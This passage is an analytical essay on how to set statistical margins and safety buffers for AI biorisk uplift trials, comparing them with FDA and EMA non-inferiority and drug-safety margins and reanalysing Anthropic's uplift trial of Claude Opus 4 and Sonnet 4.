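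Some attacks succeed only if every step in a long series works. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, shows how much this requirement changes the result, using an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 ways to choose eight of those trials contains no failures, so the estimated chance of eight successes in a row is 1/45, or 2.2%. By the same method, the estimated chance of at least one success in eight is 100%. Ten trials are too few to make the 2.2% estimate reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

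An attacker who notices a failed step and can repeat it is much more likely to succeed. With one retry per step, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and all eight succeed 72% of the time. A developer who scores a model on uninterrupted runs could therefore seriously underestimate what a patient person could do with it.

### Ratio or difference

If a policy states its margin only as a ratio, a model that raises attackers' success rate from 1% to 5% counts the same as one that raises it from 15% to 75%, because both increases are fivefold. Yet the first model adds 4 successes for every 100 attackers, and the second adds 60. A margin stated as a difference can allow a large relative increase. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a developer could clear a model that raised the success rate from 1% to 5.9%, nearly sixfold.

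The difference is a more natural measure than the ratio for estimating extra harm, because multiplying it by the number of attackers gives the expected number of extra successes. It also gives more weight to groups that are already capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that states may receive less relative uplift than amateurs, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms for groups that already have specialists and laboratories. If a model raised such a group's chance of success from 60% to 66%, the ratio would be only 1.1, but the 6-point gain would be larger than the 4-point gain of an amateur who went from 1% to 5%.

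Ratios have one advantage when a trial tests only part of an attack, as most do. Suppose a model doubles the success rate on one step, from 20% to 40%, and the chance of completing everything else is 5% with or without the model. Overall success rises from 1% to 2%, so the twofold ratio carries over to the whole attack, while the 20-point difference shrinks to 1 point. If the model doubled the success rate on three independent steps, overall success would rise eightfold. A ratio from a partial test may therefore be the better guide to the relative change, provided the developer then multiplies it by a realistic baseline.

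A ratio threshold can also be impossible to reach when the baseline is high. In its trial of whether Claude helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon, Anthropic treated a fivefold uplift as a significant additional risk, but the group without the model scored 25% on average. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that a fivefold increase would require a score of 125%.

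The risk ratio is unstable when success rates are near zero. In a hypothetical trial with 100 people per group, if 5 succeed with the model and 1 succeeds without it, the ratio is 5, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.6 to 42. If 75 succeed with the model and 15 without it, the ratio is still 5, but the interval runs from 3.1 to 8.1. In the first case, one more success without the model would halve the ratio to 2.5, and one fewer would leave it undefined. The difference in success rates in that case is much steadier, with an interval from about −1 to 9 percentage points. The risk ratio in the trial by Hong and colleagues had such a wide interval because there were only nine successes.

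Real results can rank differently on the two scales. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little experience of complex biology experiments a range of computer-based ("in silico") problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47, who could program, usually did one long task under one condition.

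| Test | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Work with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |

Virology has the largest ratio and the smallest difference, so someone deciding which capability needs safeguards first would choose virology if they compared ratios and the coding task if they compared differences.

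Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across all the tests, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio and the 4.16 appears to be one too. After adjusting for variability, they put accuracy at about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of about 12 percentage points. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of 18%, close to their adjusted figure. A fourfold threshold would lie between the two ratios, so a policy that sets one has to specify whether it applies to success rates or odds.

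### Test scores and real outcomes

Doctors often measure something quicker to observe than the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes that may be years away. This measure, called a surrogate endpoint, can mislead even when it predicts the outcome well.

After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore gave them drugs that suppress the irregular beats, including encainide and flecainide. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether this saved lives. It randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked on the surrogate measure, the frequency of irregular beats. But encainide and flecainide made death more likely. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs died, compared with 26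 of the 743 on placebo.

Biology tests for AI have a similar weakness. Among people, a high score on practical virology questions is probably a good sign of laboratory ability, because most people who can answer them learned how in a laboratory. A novice with a chatbot can get the answers without that experience, so the novice's score rises while their laboratory ability may hardly change.

Expert judgement does not remove the problem. The participants in the Amazon study never carried out their plans, so Gupta and colleagues relied on specialists to estimate the chance of success. Both groups of specialists rated the whole plan, but for the biology plans written with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and experts on terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. The study used the lower figure, which fell below its 4% threshold, although the average of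 the two would have been well above it.

Zhang and colleagues measured knowledge and found that novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. Yet in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with similar models completed the virus workflow no more often than novices without them. The two findings are compatible because choosing the correct statements about a protocol is a different task from keeping cells alive for weeks.

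Models alone also often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. An attacker who copied the models' answers might therefore have outperformed the average participant, and users may well learn to do this over time. For a knowledge test, a developer who wants to rule out a capability should look at the model's own score as well as its users' average.

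The advantage from AI also depended on what the group without it already had. In a long virology task where participants were given the key scientific paper, those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%. The task had other flaws, including a missing instruction, but the result suggests that much of the uplift in such tasks may come from finding the right source, so an attacker who already has the paper might gain little from AI.

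*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes that a well-founded claim from such a study should specify the people and the task, the AI access, the estimated effect with its interval, the human outcome, the comparison and the period. In that form, Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that access to 2025 models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% with the internet alone to 17%, over sessions of up to 13 hours. To turn this into a claim about harm, a developer would also need to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain materials and equipment, and whether anyone would stop them. Anthropic acknowledges that it is unsure how measured uplift translates into real uplift and uses a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

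Ho and Berg argue that poor benchmark scores are a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that good scores are highly ambiguous. The same reasoning applies in a bottleneck assessment, because failure at any essential step stops an attack, while success at one step is little evidence of success at the others. The computer-based results therefore rule out clearing a model on the grounds that novices could not get expert-level answers from it, but they cannot show that novices could make a weapon.

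A laboratory trial with a narrow enough interval could support clearance, because it tests steps that a written exam leaves out. But Ho and Berg note that such a trial may overstate uplift by supplying equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it because participants have less time and determination than a real attacker. A developer who wants to rule out a capability should worry more about understating uplift, because that can make a dangerous model look safe.

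## How drug regulators justify a margin

For trials of effectiveness, the FDA uses two numbers to decide how large a difference to tolerate. M1 is the comparator drug's entire effect over placebo. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it normally serves as the margin.

M1 is the comparator's effect over placebo. The new trial has no placebo group, so statisticians estimate M1 from earlier placebo-controlled trials, usually taking the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval rather than the point estimate. M2 is the largest acceptable loss of that effect. It is a judgement, often expressed through the share of the effect that the new drug must keep, called the preserved fraction. If M1 is 10 points and the new drug must preserve at least 60% of it, M2 is 4 points.

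M2 cannot exceed M1, even if doctors think the comparator's whole effect is too small to matter. Suppose the comparator cures 5 more people in every 100 than a placebo, and doctors would accept a new drug that cures 8 fewer than the comparator. With a margin of 8 points, a new drug could pass despite curing fewer people than the placebo.

FDA also treats near misses on the two numbers differently. Failing to rule out a loss of M1 is like failing to beat a placebo, so FDA would rarely accept it. But if a trial aimed to show that the drug preserves at least 50% of the effect and the data support only 48%, FDA may still accept the drug.

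### Reteplase

Reteplase dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Its maker tested it against streptokinase, the older clot-dissolving drug whose value doctors had been slow to recognise. FDA describes how it arrived at the margin:

1. Statisticians pooled all the placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. The drug lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points. This was M1.
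2. FDA judged that a new drug should keep at least half of the benefit. M2 was therefore 2.1/2 = 1.05 points.
3. The new trial, called INJECT, had to show that reteplase raised mortality by less than 1.05 points compared with streptokinase.

INJECT enrolled about 6,000 patients. After 35 days, 9.02% of those on reteplase and 9.53% of those on streptokinase had died, a difference of −0.51 percentage points. The FDA allowed a one-sided 5% error rate in this case, which puts the upper end of the confidence interval at about 0.7 percentage points. That was below the margin, and the FDA approved reteplase.

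If streptokinase saves at least 2.1 lives per 100 patients compared with no treatment, and reteplase saves at most 1.05 fewer than streptokinase, then reteplase saves at least 1.05 per 100 compared with no treatment. This holds only under the constancy assumption, which is that streptokinase works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. Deaths among untreated patients were falling as general care improved, so the FDA stated the margin as a ratio for later drugs of this kind.

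The same steps work with ratios, as in FDA's example of ximelagatran, which was compared with warfarin for preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. In six earlier trials, the rate of strokes and similar events on warfarin was 0.361 times the rate on placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. Using the upper limit as the cautious estimate, losing warfarin's whole benefit would multiply a patient's risk by 1/0.527 = 1.898, which is M1. FDA required the new drug to keep at least half of warfarin's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale, so M2 was the square root of 1.898, or 1.378.

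In the new trial, the rate with ximelagatran was 1.39 times the rate with warfarin, and the confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 2.12. Its upper end exceeds both M2 and M1, so the trial does not show even that ximelagatran is better than a placebo.

### Two ways to combine old and new trials

Statisticians used the fixed-margin method in both examples. It is also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the earlier trials and another for the new trial. The alternative is the synthesis method, which combines all the data in one calculation without setting a value for M1.

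Let *H* be the comparator's estimated benefit over placebo in the earlier trials, with standard error SEₕ. Let *N* be the new drug's estimated benefit over the comparator in the new trial, with standard error SEₙ. (*N* is negative if the new drug did worse.) Then *H* + *N* estimates the new drug's benefit over placebo, although no trial compared the two directly.

Under the fixed-margin method, M1 is *H* − 1.96 SEₕ. The new drug has some effect if the lower end of the interval for *N* is above −M1:

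*N* − 1.96 SEₙ > −(*H* − 1.96 SEₕ)

Moving the terms around gives

*H* + *N* > 1.96 × (SEₕ + SEₙ).

The synthesis method treats *H* + *N* as a single estimate. The errors in the old and new trials are independent, so their squares add, and the condition becomes

*H* + *N* > 1.96 × √(SEₕ² + SEₙ²).

The fixed-margin method is harder to pass because SEₕ + SEₙ is always larger than √(SEₕ² + SEₙ²). It allows for both estimates being too favourable by almost two standard errors at once, which rarely happens when their errors are independent. If the two standard errors are equal, their sum is 41% larger than the square root, and a drug with no effect would pass about 0.3% of the time instead of 2.5%, provided the comparator still works as it did before.

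To require a preserved fraction *q*, the analyst multiplies both *H* and SEₕ by 1 − *q* in either formula.

The fixed-margin and synthesis methods can reach different conclusions from the same data. Two trials compared Xeloda, a cancer drug in tablet form, with a standard combination of two drugs for advanced colorectal cancer. According to FDA, ten earlier trials showed that patients who received only one of the two drugs died at 1.264 times the rate of patients who received both, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.46. M1 was therefore 1.09, the lower end of that interval. In the first Xeloda trial, the death rates in the two groups were almost identical, but the confidence interval for their ratio reached 1.18. Because 1.18 is above M1, the fixed-margin method gave no assurance that Xeloda kept any of the second drug's benefit, while the synthesis method showed that Xeloda lost no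 more than 90% of it.

FDA had wanted the drug to preserve at least half the comparator's benefit. Only the second trial showed this, with a loss of at most 39%, but FDA relaxed the requirement because there were two trials. It now recommends the stricter fixed-margin method for showing that a drug works at all, and accepts the synthesis method for showing that it preserves enough of the comparator's effect.

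The European Medicines Agency takes a similar position in its consultation draft, which would replace guidelines from 2000 and 2005. Comments closed on 31 May 2026, and in August the agency still listed the document as a draft. The agency warns against relying on the fixed-margin method's larger standard error to protect against a comparator that has become less effective, because the amount of protection depends on the new trial's precision, which nobody knows at the planning stage. It therefore usually expects a preserved fraction clearly above zero.

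It also denies that preserving a fraction of the effect is a clinical justification in itself. Suppose a drug saves 80 of every 100 patients who would otherwise die. A new drug that preserved half of this effect would save 40, and few doctors would accept the 40 additional deaths. Someone still has to explain what losing that share of the effect would mean for patients.

Neither method can produce a usable margin when past trials do not reliably show that the comparator works. By 1980 researchers had completed six large trials of aspirin for preventing death after a heart attack. Five favoured aspirin, but in the other, which was the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, which means no effect, FDA concludes that aspirin cannot serve as the comparator in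 a non-inferiority trial of mortality. Leaving out the unfavourable trial would produce a usable margin, but FDA rejects this unless there is a good scientific reason for the exclusion.

The FDA accepts a margin for bacterial pneumonia even though it has no placebo-controlled trials to base one on. In two large sets of hospital records from the 1930s to 1950, between 31% and 41% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of those given antibacterial drugs. The patients were not randomised and medicine has changed since, but the gap is so large that the FDA considers a margin of about 10 percentage points safe. Weak historical evidence can support a margin when the effect is very large, but not when it is modest.

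### Margins for ruling out harm

When a trial aims to rule out harm, as drug safety trials and uplift trials do, there is no earlier benefit from which to derive a margin. Such a trial has no equivalent of M1, so historical data cannot set the largest permissible margin. For drug safety trials, the European Medicines Agency asks for a clinical justification, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

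The best-known margins of this kind are for diabetes drugs. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, which the FDA had approved because it lowered blood sugar. They found that patients taking it had 1.43 times the odds of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.98. Lowering blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint, had apparently not protected patients' hearts.

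FDA responded with new requirements in FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008). Companies had to compare the rate of serious cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, in people taking the new drug and people in a control group. The upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio determined what happened next:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or above | The company needs more data before approval |
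| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | FDA may approve the drug, but the company generally has to run a further trial afterwards |
| Below 1.3 | FDA may approve the drug, generally without a further cardiovascular trial |

FDA gave no derivation for either number. The sample sizes suggest one reason for having two. What matters in such a trial is the number of events, because patients who stay well reveal little about the ratio. With two equal groups, a 2.5% error rate, 90% power and a drug that truly has no effect on risk, the number of events needed to rule out a ratio *R* is approximately

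4 × (1.96 + 1.282)² / (ln *R*)².

For 1.8 this gives about 122 events, and for 1.3 about 611. If 2% of patients have an event each year, collecting 122 events requires following about 3,000 people for two years, and collecting 611 requires following about 10,000 people for three years. A company could collect 122 events in the trials it runs before approval, especially if it enrolled high-risk patients, as FDA recommended. Collecting 611 would have delayed every new diabetes drug by years. The choice of 1.8 was probably partly a concession to this, since an 80% increase in heart attacks is hard to defend on medical grounds.

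The looser margin allowed some extra risk for a while. With 122 events, a drug could pass the first stage with an observed ratio of up to about 1.26, so a drug that truly raised the risk by 30% would pass about 43% of the time. FDA partly guarded against this by looking at the estimate as well as the interval. It said an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end of the interval was below 1.8.

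RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, reports that none of the trials that followed found an increased risk of ischaemic events, which are caused by blocked blood flow. Some found a reduction. The trial of empagliflozin was designed to rule out harm but showed a benefit, with a risk ratio of 0.86 (interval 0.74 to 0.99) for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death.

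One trial also showed that a margin only protects against the harms researchers choose to count. Saxagliptin passed easily, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval from 0.89 to 1.12. But patients taking it were 27% more likely to be hospitalized for heart failure, which was not part of the main outcome.

In October 2018, FDA asked an advisory committee whether to keep the requirement and put both numbers up for discussion. The members voted 10 to 9 to keep ruling out excess cardiovascular risk for all new diabetes drugs. FDA nevertheless dropped the uniform margins in draft guidance, announced in March 2020, that would replace the 2008 rule (FDA, 2020). According to The Pharma Letter's *FDA updates guidance for type 2 diabetes meds* (2020), the draft no longer asks every company to rule out a specific degree of ischaemic risk and instead calls for a broader look at safety, including in older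 patients and those with chronic kidney disease.

The good results do not show that the rule was a mistake. In 2008 nobody knew whether the next drug would resemble rosiglitazone, and without large trials FDA would have learned much less about heart failure or the drugs that prevent deaths. But a decade of trials without an increase in ischaemic events made it harder to justify presuming that every new diabetes drug might cause them.

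### How often researchers explain their margins

Regulators' guidelines are much stricter than common practice. In 2016, Sunita Rehal and colleagues reported that 98% of 168 articles in leading medical journals stated a margin, but only 46% gave a reason for it. In *Non-Inferiority Trials* (2024), Sengul, Escobar and colleagues examined 823 trials published in 2014 and 2019. About 95% stated the margin in both years. The share that justified it rose from 37% to 57%, largely because more researchers took patients' values into account. Only 3% in 2014 and 5% in 2019 reported how much of the comparator's effect the margin would preserve.

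*A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* (Totton, Julious and colleagues, 2024) examined 114 trials funded by British public bodies, whereas many trials in other such reviews come from companies seeking approval. It found a justification for the margin in 62 trials. Of these, 49 appealed to clinical importance, usually on the advice of doctors and sometimes of patients, and 13 used statistical considerations. Only six used both, as guidelines recommend. Without a statistical justification, a trial may show that a new treatment is close to the old one, but it cannot show that either is better than nothing.

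Readers also have difficulty checking whether researchers chose the margin before they saw the data. Medical journals require researchers to register trials publicly in advance, but *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found a margin in the initial registration of only 8 out of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015. For another 20, researchers first entered the margin after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome. Among 327 trials first posted in 2022 and 2023, researchers registered a margin at the start for 9%, and justified it for only six of those.

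This does not prove that researchers changed their margins after seeing the results. Trial protocols, which Reinaud and colleagues did not examine, may well state the margins. But protocols are not always public, so readers often have to trust that the margin was set beforehand. Reinaud and colleagues recommend making the margin a compulsory field in trial registries, which would take almost no effort.

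### Judgement and cost

Drug companies have complained that M2 is too vague. Pink Sheet's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that AstraZeneca called FDA's 2010 draft definition "hopelessly subjective" and warned that it could keep good drugs off the market. Pfizer wanted FDA to settle margins with companies in an open forum, with advice from clinicians. FDA left the definition unchanged in its final 2016 guidance.

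M2 is subjective, as the companies said, but that is a poor reason to abandon it. Anyone who approves a drug by comparing it with another drug accepts some possible loss of benefit, whether or not they state how much. The real weakness is that two competent groups of experts could choose different margins for the same disease, and Pfizer's proposal addresses this.

A more serious objection is that researchers choose a margin based on the size of trial they can afford. Preserving more of the comparator's effect requires a smaller margin, which requires a much larger sample. The table shows this for reteplase, assuming 9.5% mortality with either drug, a one-sided error rate of 5% and 90% power.

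| Share of streptokinase's benefit preserved | Margin | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 2.1 points | 3,300 |
| 50% | 1.05 points | 13,400 |
| 75% | 0.525 points | 53,400 |
| 90% | 0.21 points | 334,000 |

INJECT had about 3,000 patients per group, roughly enough for the first row. If the two drugs had been equally good, the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of meeting the 1.05-point margin. It succeeded because slightly fewer patients died on reteplase.

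FDA acknowledges that the usual requirement to preserve 50% exists at least partly because trials to preserve 60% or more would be impractically large. It justifies this by saying that practicality may influence M2 but not M1. The company must still show that the drug works, however large a trial that takes. If M1 is too small for a feasible non-inferiority trial, as with aspirin, FDA expects a different kind of study, such as one in which all patients receive the established treatment and are randomly assigned to add either the new drug or a placebo.

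The European Medicines Agency is stricter. Its draft says that if no feasible trial can exclude an important loss of benefit, researchers should acknowledge that they cannot show what they wanted to show at the expected standard, rather than define an "arbitrary achievable margin".

The two agencies also differ over drugs with other advantages. FDA may allow a larger M2 for a drug that is safer or easier to tolerate. *Clinical Equivalence and Non-Inferiority* (Mahon, Chambers and Taylor, 2020), a draft report for Britain's health technology assessor NICE, records that the existing European guideline allowed this too. The new draft European guideline does not let a company plan a wider margin because of advantages it expects. The company has to demonstrate them in the trial, and regulators can then weigh them against any loss of effectiveness.

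The European position is better on both points because it separates what loss is tolerable from what a trial can show. A company that can afford only a trial large enough to rule out a 2-point increase in deaths still learns something, and doctors may decide that this is enough for patients who cannot take the older drug. But the company's budget is no evidence that a 2-point increase is acceptable. FDA's harm margins for diabetes drugs are harder to defend here than its 50% rule, because no M1 limits how far a harm margin can be widened to reduce trial costs.

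## Setting a margin for a dangerous capability

A developer that wants to clear an AI model has no M1, because no earlier experiment shows how much uplift a society can absorb. Someone has to set the margin by deciding how much additional harm is tolerable, which is the counterpart of M2, and then working back to the uplift that would cause that harm.

A loose counterpart of M1 may still be possible. A model reaches Anthropic's second biological threshold, for new kinds of weapon, if it can replace the scarce specialists (perhaps a few hundred worldwide) whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Researchers could measure how much a human expert's advice improves people's results on a harmless task, then reject any margin at least that large, since few people would accept giving every would-be attacker a free expert adviser. Like M1, this ceiling would only exclude absurd margins,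 and the choice of a margin below it would still depend on how much harm is tolerable.

### Working back from tolerable harm

The numbers in this example are pure invention. Suppose 50 people or groups a year seriously attempt a biological attack, 1 in 10,000 of them would succeed without AI, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people on average. The expected toll without AI is

50 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 500 deaths a year.

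If a model multiplies the chance of success by *R*, it adds 500 × (*R* − 1) expected deaths a year. A society that tolerates 500 additional deaths can therefore accept an *R* of at most 2, and the margin is a twofold uplift. In general, with *A* attackers a year, a chance *s* of success without AI, *D* deaths per success and *T* tolerable additional deaths, the margin is

*R* = 1 + *T*/(*A* × *s* × *D*).

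The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The ranges are also invented, but they are not obviously too wide.

| Input | Low value | Margin | High value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers a year | 5 | 11-fold | 500 | 1.1-fold |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 101-fold | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1-fold |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 101-fold | 10 million | 1.01-fold |
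| Tolerable additional deaths a year | 50 | 1.1-fold | 5,000 | 11-fold |

A tenfold change in any of the four inputs changes *R* − 1 by a factor of ten, so the most uncertain input matters most. With these ranges, that input is the number of deaths per success, which changes the harm from a twofold uplift by a factor of 10,000. Uplift, the only link that an uplift trial measures, matters much less. Increasing *R* from 1.5 to 5 raises the additional deaths from 250 to 2,000, a factor of eight.

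The average number of deaths is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on rare disasters. If 99 in 100 successful attacks killed 1,000 people and the other killed 10 million, the average would be about 101,000, and almost all of it would come from the one disaster. Data on ordinary attacks would be of little help in estimating the average.

The formula also assumes that the model does not change the number of attackers. Some people may never try because they expect to fail, and a capable assistant might change their minds. If the model doubled the number of attackers, the toll would rise from 500 to 1,000 even with no uplift, which would use up the whole tolerable amount and leave a margin of *R* = 1. An uplift trial cannot detect this effect because the researchers recruit the participants.

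If the margin is stated as a difference, developers don't have to guess how often attackers succeed without AI, because the largest tolerable increase in the chance of success is *T*/(*A* × *D*). In the example, it is 0.01 percentage points, from 0.01% to 0.02%. No feasible trial could measure so small a difference, and nobody could run one on complete attacks anyway. Developers therefore have to measure uplift on part of an attack. A ratio usually carries over to complete attacks better than a difference does, but using one requires an estimate of the chance of success without AI.

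### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

Few developers have published an uplift trial with a margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), a table covering seven developers, listed only one trial, which Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's trial is still the fullest published example of how a company uses a margin to make a decision.

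Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed and research tools switched on. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5 times or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk, while an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's account of the trial does not include the analysis behind these thresholds. If uplift on the written task carried over exactly to real attacks, a threshold of 2.8 times would allow additional harm equal to 1.8 times the harm expected without AI, or 900 deaths a year in the invented example above.

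| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

The estimates for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were both below the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Opus 4 was too close to the threshold to rule out the dangerous capability, and released it with ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security against model theft and filters that block help with weapons. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them. Comparing only the estimates with the threshold would have cleared both models, so Anthropic must have made some allowance for error, though it didn't publish a calculation.

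The obvious calculation is the upper end of the confidence interval, as in a drug trial. This is difficult here because Anthropic does not define the ± in its account of the trial. It could mean the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), a 95% confidence interval for the average, or the standard error. For a ratio, an approximate upper bound with a 2.5% error rate is

uplift × exp(1.96 × √(*e*₁² + *e*₀²)),

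where *e*₁ and *e*₀ are the standard errors of the two averages, each divided by its own average. Suppose the ± is a standard deviation and each group had nine people. For Sonnet 4, the standard errors are 11/√9 = 3.7 points and 13/√9 = 4.3 points, so *e*₁ is 0.09 and *e*₀ is 0.17. The upper bound is then 1.70 × 1.46, or about 2.5. The other readings give much higher bounds:

| Meaning of ± | Upper bound, Sonnet 4 | Upper bound, Opus 4 |
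|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Standard error | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Opus 4 is above 2.8 under every interpretation of the ±, so Anthropic was right not to clear it. Sonnet 4 passes only if the ± is a standard deviation.

The standard error is the least likely of the three. It would imply a standard deviation of about 39 points in the internet group, which is near the maximum for scores that average 25%. Nearly everyone would have had to score close to 0% or 100%. Choosing between the other two is harder. In a separate test of how often the models respond harmlessly, Anthropic reports 98.43% ± 0.30% for Opus 4. The standard deviation of such yes-or-no results would be about 12 points, so the ± there must mean something else, probably a 95% interval. If Anthropic used ± the same way in the uplift trial, Sonnet 4's upper bound was about 3.0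 and the trial did not clear the model. All these bounds are rough because the groups were so small, but a company could remove the ambiguity by defining ±.

The verdict also depends on which of the two lines is the margin. With a margin of 5, Opus 4 would pass on the first two readings as well. But the 5-fold line was a poor one for this test because, as Ho and Berg's criticism implies, no model could have reached it when the internet group averaged 25%. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, no model could have reached the 0.8 line either, since it required a score of 105%. Only the 2.8-fold line, which corresponds to a score of 70%, could have given an unfavourable result.

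Anthropic had other reasons for clearing Sonnet 4. Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that had not needed the safeguards and whose uplift was 1.53 under the updated grading. But on the two long virology tasks, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635, between the 50% line for ruling the capability out and the 80% line for ruling it in. Anthropic's statement that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold" is accurate, but that is the wrong threshold for clearing a model. Participants in the uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. The clearance was reasonable if one trusts the comparison with Sonnet 3.7, but the uplift trial is weaker evidence for it than the trial's numbers make it appear.

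### Why the pass mark should be below the danger line

Even a developer that knew exactly how much uplift was intolerable would need to set the pass mark for its tests below that level. One reason is sampling error, which a confidence interval already allows for and a larger trial reduces. If Anthropic had put 36 people in each group instead of nine and found the same averages and spread of scores, Sonnet 4's upper bound on the 95% reading would have fallen from 3.0 to about 2.3, and the model would have passed.

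Adding participants to a text-based trial would not make a written plan a better proxy for an attack. Anthropic calls such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It still kept a similar threshold and described this as conservative. That is correct if uplift is larger on paper than in practice, as it may be when the hardest steps happen in a laboratory.

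The opposite could also be true. Suppose a plan works only if three separate parts are right, and a group's average score is the chance of getting each part right. Then 1.6% of the internet group's plans would work and 25% of the Opus 4 group's, so a 2.5-fold difference in scores would become a 16-fold difference in working plans. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical error, so the plans might all have failed. A developer therefore needs a separate allowance for error in the proxy, and has to say in which direction it expects that error.

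The remaining reason is growth before the next test. A released model can become more useful to an attacker as people find better prompts and connect it to better tools, and a company may use a more capable successor internally before testing it fully. The distance a company keeps from the danger line to allow for this is a safety buffer. Between Anthropic's two rounds of testing, the highest measured uplift rose from 1.53 to 2.53, a factor of 1.65. If the next round brought the same growth, a model would have to be below 2.8/1.65 = 1.69 now to stay under the line. Sonnet 4, at 1.70, would just miss even if the trial had no sampling error. (Both estimates come from small groups, so the growth rate is itself uncertain.)

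To see how the allowances combine, suppose that a fourfold uplift in real attacks is intolerable. The developer thinks real uplift could be 1.5 times what the test shows, and that better tools could raise it by 30% before the next test. The upper end of the measured interval must then be below

4/(1.5 × 1.3) = 2.05.

If the interval is read as a 95% interval, its upper end is about 1.8 times the estimate in a trial as small as Anthropic's. To pass, a model would need an estimate below about 1.15, so one with a measured uplift of only 20% would fail.

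Multiplying the allowances assumes that all the errors go the wrong way at once, as FDA's fixed-margin method does. If the proxy is as likely to overstate uplift as to understate it, an analyst can instead combine its error with the sampling error, as the synthesis method does for old and new trials. The estimate would then have to be below about 1.5. Growth can't be included in that calculation because it acts in only one direction. But the synthesis method works for drugs because statisticians know both standard errors. Here the proxy's allowance, also 1.5, is a guess, so multiplying the allowances is safer because it sets a stricter limit.

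A developer should publish each allowance separately because each is reduced in a different way. More participants reduce sampling error, better tasks reduce the proxy gap, and more frequent tests reduce the growth buffer. If the developer publishes only the final pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether a change in the mark reflects a better test or a greater tolerance for harm.

Companies have found growth buffers hard to set. Anthropic's first policy included a "6× buffer" between current models and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further progress would affect a model's results, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the buffer's size. The same revision allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between full assessments instead of three. Anthropic argued that the shorter interval had made its teams prefer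 frequent tests to thorough ones. But a longer interval requires a larger buffer, because if uplift can grow by 30% in three months, it can grow by 69% in six.

### Thresholds in current frameworks

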